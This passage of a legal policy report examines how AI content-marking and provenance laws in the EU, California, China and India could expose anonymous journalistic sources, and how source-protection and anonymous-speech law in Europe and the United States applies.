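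The Act does not require a mark to identify the user. Its explanatory text, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853* (2025), lists techniques that companies may use, including watermarks, metadata, fingerprints and "logging methods". With logging, a company keeps a record of what its system produced and checks suspect files against it. A source might be safer with a visible watermark than with such a log, because the company could store the log with her account details.

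The duty does not apply to AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Brightening a photograph would probably be exempt, but replacing a face would not. A faithful translation is harder to classify because it changes every word but keeps the meaning. Anthropic marks translations even though it is unclear whether the duty covers them.

Publishers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, the rule for text generally applies only when it is published to inform the public about certain topics of public interest. The rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that edited the employee's translated letter would therefore not need to label it, though the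 watermark might still be detectable.

A code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the mandatory duties in Article 50. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced the final version on 10 June and described it as voluntary. Anthropic counted about 190 signatory organisations by August.

### California's rules for AI, platforms and cameras

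California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. AB 853 later moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. SB 1000 rewrote parts of the Act with immediate effect on 30 September 2026.

The current text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. As far as technically feasible, they must put a hidden mark in the pictures, video and audio that the system creates or alters. The duty does not cover text. The mark must give:

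- the company's name, and the name and version of the system;
- the time and date;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content.

The mark must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and removing background noise from audio do not require a mark, but the list of exceptions does not include disguising a voice.

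Together, the time and the identifier describe a single use of the tool, and a company that logs requests could match them to an account. The Act neither requires such a log nor clearly forbids one. It does prohibit companies from demanding more personal information than the Act strictly requires before letting people use an AI system. Read literally, this might rule out many compulsory accounts, but companies are likely to argue for a narrower meaning.

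The Act's main privacy rule concerns the free tool that each company must offer for checking its marks. Under SB 942, the tool could not show "personal provenance data", which included details of a device that could be associated with a particular user. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) shows that AB 853 then excluded anything contained in a digital signature from that category, so a certificate unique to one phone would have fallen outside the protection.

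SB 1000 removed the term and with it the exclusion for signatures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The tool now may not show any personal information unless the person it concerns has expressly agreed to include it. The company must first warn that person that the information cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that companies also may not keep personal information from files that people check, beyond what the Act strictly requires. These rules apply to the company and its tool, so an employer who opened the same file in another program could still read whatever was in it.

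From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in a standard format and let users inspect it. Platforms also may not knowingly strip a digital signature if they can feasibly keep it. The law defines a digital signature as a method that "identifies the user or entity" vouching for the information, so the ban has no exception for a signature made with a key that only one phone uses. The ban also covers messaging services that can send content to more than 100 people at once, so an app that now protects sources by removing credentials may have to stop. The Act does not prevent a source from removing credentials before she uploads the file.

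Camera makers' duties begin on 1 January 2028 and cover phones, cameras and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from that date. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3*, as published by Public.Law, a device must offer its owner the option of including the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date of capture. It must also embed hidden provenance data by default. Both duties apply only as far as they are technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted standards.

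This information includes no name or serial number, but it does include the capture time and phone model, which reduced the hospital's 6,000 possible sources to six. A phone that followed the law could still leave the employee among those six unless she had turned the feature off.

An earlier draft of AB 853 would have given a source more protection. As the Senate committee described it in July 2025, the draft required makers to tell people about the provenance settings when they first used the camera, show an indicator whenever the device added provenance data, and let users opt out. It also banned platforms from keeping personal provenance data. The enacted bill has none of these protections. Its word "option" suggests that owners can still refuse, and industry opponents understood it that way, but makers do not have to tell owners that the feature is on. The legislature also dropped a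 ban on tools designed mainly to remove provenance marks. That ban would have made it harder for a source to clean a file.

The California Assembly's *AB 853* (2025) describes lawmakers' plan to sort all media by labelling AI content "fake" and everything from recording devices "real", and to have social media show the labels clearly. If the plan worked, a missing "real" label would count against a source who had turned off their device's labelling for safety. The sponsor of SB 1000 later raised a related concern, that visible labels imply unlabelled content is authentic even when it isn't.

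### China's labels and India's identifiers

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Four government bodies issued them jointly, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. AI services must add visible labels to many kinds of content and a hidden label to each file's metadata. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that the hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a content number. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks.

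Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files. If a platform finds a hidden label, Article 6 requires it to add a prominent notice for the public, according to the translation in Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People who post AI content must also declare it.

A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one, the user agreement makes the user's responsibilities clear, and the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*, 2025). Asking for a less conspicuous file therefore creates a record of the request. The file still carries the hidden label, and Article 10 of the measures forbids anyone to delete a label "maliciously". The measures don't define that word, so a source who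 removed a label to protect herself could not be sure that a court would accept her reason.

China's earlier rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify their users' real identities, for example with a phone number or identity card. A provider that keeps the content number with the verified account can trace the file to a person, even though the number itself does not contain a name.

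India's rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Remfry & Sagar's *India* (2026). Services that help people create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) reports that these services must not let anyone remove the label or metadata. Large social networks must also ask users whether their posts are synthetic and use automated tools to check the answers.

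The identifier must help trace the "computer resource" that generated or modified the content. Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media* interprets this ambiguous term as the service's computer rather than the user's, so the metadata would identify the tool and perhaps the request, as in California. Another legal summary, Mondaq's *Regulation of AI-Generated/Deepfake Content and Synthetically Generated Information (SGI) in India*, still expects more traceability, and less anonymity for users who break the rules.

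India gives sources who use AI for ordinary tasks a clearer exemption than Europe does. Good-faith editing, transcription, translation and accessibility improvements do not count as synthetic content unless they produce a false or misleading record, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content*. Replacing a face might still count as synthetic content. DW reports that platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove content when the authorities order it, which leaves little time to establish that a disputed clip is real.

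The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Law | Is a mark compulsory? | Must it identify a person? | May a user remove it? | Who keeps records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, for AI output, including text | No | Article 50 does not forbid it | AI companies, if they choose logging as a method |
| California AI Transparency Act | Yes, for AI pictures, video and audio; on by default in new cameras from 2028 | No, but AI marks need a time and a unique identifier | The Act does not forbid it, but large platforms may not knowingly strip signatures from 2027 | AI companies may, but the Act requires no log of users |
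| China's labelling measures | Yes | No, but a content number may lead to a verified account | Not "maliciously" | AI services, for at least six months if they leave out the visible label |
| India's 2026 rules | Yes, with metadata where technically feasible | No, but it needs a unique identifier | Services may not enable it | Services, which under older rules keep registration details for 180 days after an account closes |

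### Whether compulsory marks lead to compulsory names

Masnick argues that once marking is mandatory, an identity requirement becomes trivial to add and therefore "close to inevitable". The expensive step is getting every camera and AI tool to write provenance data and every platform to read it. After that, a government would only need to require one more field, for which the identity assertion already provides a format. Masnick also points to the spread of laws that make people prove their age or identity before viewing content. A similar law could require people to identify themselves before publishing it.

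Legislators can reply that they left out personal data. None of the four laws requires the mark to include a name, and California's privacy rules became stricter in 2026. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A government that wanted names would have to pass a new rule in public, and opponents could fight it.

That reply describes the law as it stands, but California amended its Act twice within a year. One amendment passed without the protections proposed for camera users, and the next added protections for people who use AI tools, so the changes don't all go in the same direction. China required identity checks before it required these labels, so its case doesn't support Masnick. It shows that the two can easily work together, but not that one leads to the other. The evidence supports the claim that mandates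 make identity rules easier to introduce, but not that they make such rules "inevitable".

Well-meaning regulators may also overlook the risk, as WITNESS fears. Phillips, whose law firm has helped companies apply the EU's transparency rules, writes that before WITNESS launched its report, the assumption was always that rules on watermarking and provenance were inherently positive.

### The legal protection of sources in Europe

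*Goodwin v United Kingdom* (1996), the leading European judgment on journalists' sources, concerned William Goodwin, a trainee journalist at The Engineer. In November 1989 he received a telephone tip about the finances of a company called Tetra. The information apparently came from a confidential corporate plan. Tetra had eight numbered copies of the latest draft, and one had disappeared from a room left unattended for an hour. English courts ordered Goodwin to hand over notes that would identify the source, and fined him £5,000 when he refused.

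The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 7 that the order had violated his freedom of expression. It held that a state can force a journalist to reveal a source only for "an overriding requirement in the public interest", and that Tetra's wish to find a disloyal employee was not enough. But the judgment did not prevent Tetra from counting its copies and asking who had been in the building. It protected the journalist's notes, whereas a provenance record may be in the file itself or on a manufacturer's server.

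In a later case, *Sanoma Uitgevers v the Netherlands* (2010), Dutch police demanded a car magazine's original photographs of an illegal street race to identify a car linked to a robbery. The magazine had taken the photographs after promising to hide the participants' identities, and it planned to edit the pictures before publication. The court unanimously found a violation because no independent body had to approve such a demand before the magazine complied. The ruling protects a newsroom that publishes a cleaned copy of a source's picture and keeps the signed original, although a judge could still order it to hand over the original in a sufficiently serious case.

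The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied almost in full since 8 August 2025, puts similar protection into EU law. Article 4 limits when states can force media organisations or their staff to reveal information that could identify sources, or search or spy on them to get it. A state must show an overriding reason in the public interest, act proportionately and normally get prior approval from a judge or another independent authority.

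Article 4 also protects people who might know about a source because of their "regular or professional relationship" with a media organisation. A newsroom's technology supplier might qualify. The maker of the source's phone, or an AI company whose customer is the source rather than the newspaper, seems less likely to. If a court ruled that these companies did not qualify, the authorities could ask them about the source without meeting the standard for asking the reporter, though ordinary data protection and criminal procedure law would still apply.

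The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learned of through their work. Article 16 requires anyone who receives such a report through an official channel to keep confidential the person's identity and any information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce it. The metadata of an attached photograph fits that description well. The article allows disclosure in investigations and court proceedings where it is necessary and proportionate.

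The directive gives less protection to someone who goes straight to a newspaper. Public disclosure normally qualifies only if earlier reports led to no appropriate action, if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the matter safely. A chained fire exit in a full hospital could count as an imminent danger, but building safety may fall outside the areas of EU law that the directive covers, so protection could depend on whether national law goes further. If an employer later identifies an anonymous whistleblower, she can still claim protection from retaliation, which may help her keep her job but can't restore her anonymity.

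### Anonymous speech and reporters' records in the United States

The US Constitution protects anonymous speech more directly. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law requiring election literature to name its author. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

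An American law that required every published photograph to name its maker would face a serious challenge under *McIntyre*. A rule that made cameras record their model and the time resembles that case less, because it compels no one to give a name. The Supreme Court has still allowed some disclosure requirements, including one in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) that made some political advertisements identify who paid for them. *McIntyre* also restricts only governments, so it does not stop a private hospital from reading a photograph's metadata and dismissing the employee it identifies.

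Reporters have no equivalent federal protection for their sources. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment does not let reporters withhold information from grand juries. Nearly every state now offers some protection through legislation or court decisions. California, which requires provenance marks, has a shield for journalists in its constitution, but state shields do not bind prosecutors in federal criminal cases.

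The House of Representatives passed a federal shield bill, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but the Senate blocked it that December. Congress does not appear to have passed a federal shield law by early December 2026. The PRESS Act would have limited the government's power to demand journalists' records, whether from the journalists or from phone and internet companies, but it would probably not have covered an AI company's records about a source's own account.

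Without such a law, reporters depend partly on the Justice Department's own rules. In April 2025 the department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in leak investigations. The FBI searched Hannah Natanson's home nine months later.

### How the rules work in practice

A marking law can affect people outside its jurisdiction. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. An American source who uses its models therefore gets a mark that only EU law requires, including on text, which California's law does not cover. In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that worked on the EU code's marking rules described them as aligned with California's. This gives companies good reason to build one system for both places.

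Privacy rules may not spread as easily, and they also need enforcement. In California, the attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that individuals cannot sue under the Act. If a checking tool illegally displayed a source's name, the source would have to rely on a public lawyer to take the case or find a claim under another law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported that the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI, so the Act could also be challenged in court.

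EU authorities can impose much larger fines for breaches of Article 50 of the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The extended deadline passed only on 2 December 2026, so there is little record yet of how they will use this power. A company risks these fines if it fails to mark its output, but data protection authorities would deal with a company that keeps an unnecessary log of its users.

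In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official at China's internet regulator says major platforms complied quickly with the rules, though this is the regulator's assessment of its own policy. The official also says that, to save money, platforms do not have to detect unlabelled AI content and the hidden label records only the most recent platform that distributed a file. An investigator would therefore not find the file's full route in its label.

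The laws that protect sources have been slow to take effect. EU countries had until December 2021 to adopt the Whistleblower Directive, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them for missing the deadline. Germany's fine was €34 million. Goodwin waited more than six years for the judgment in his favour, but kept his source's name secret throughout. The Dutch magazine won its case in 2010, eight years after it gave the police its photographs.
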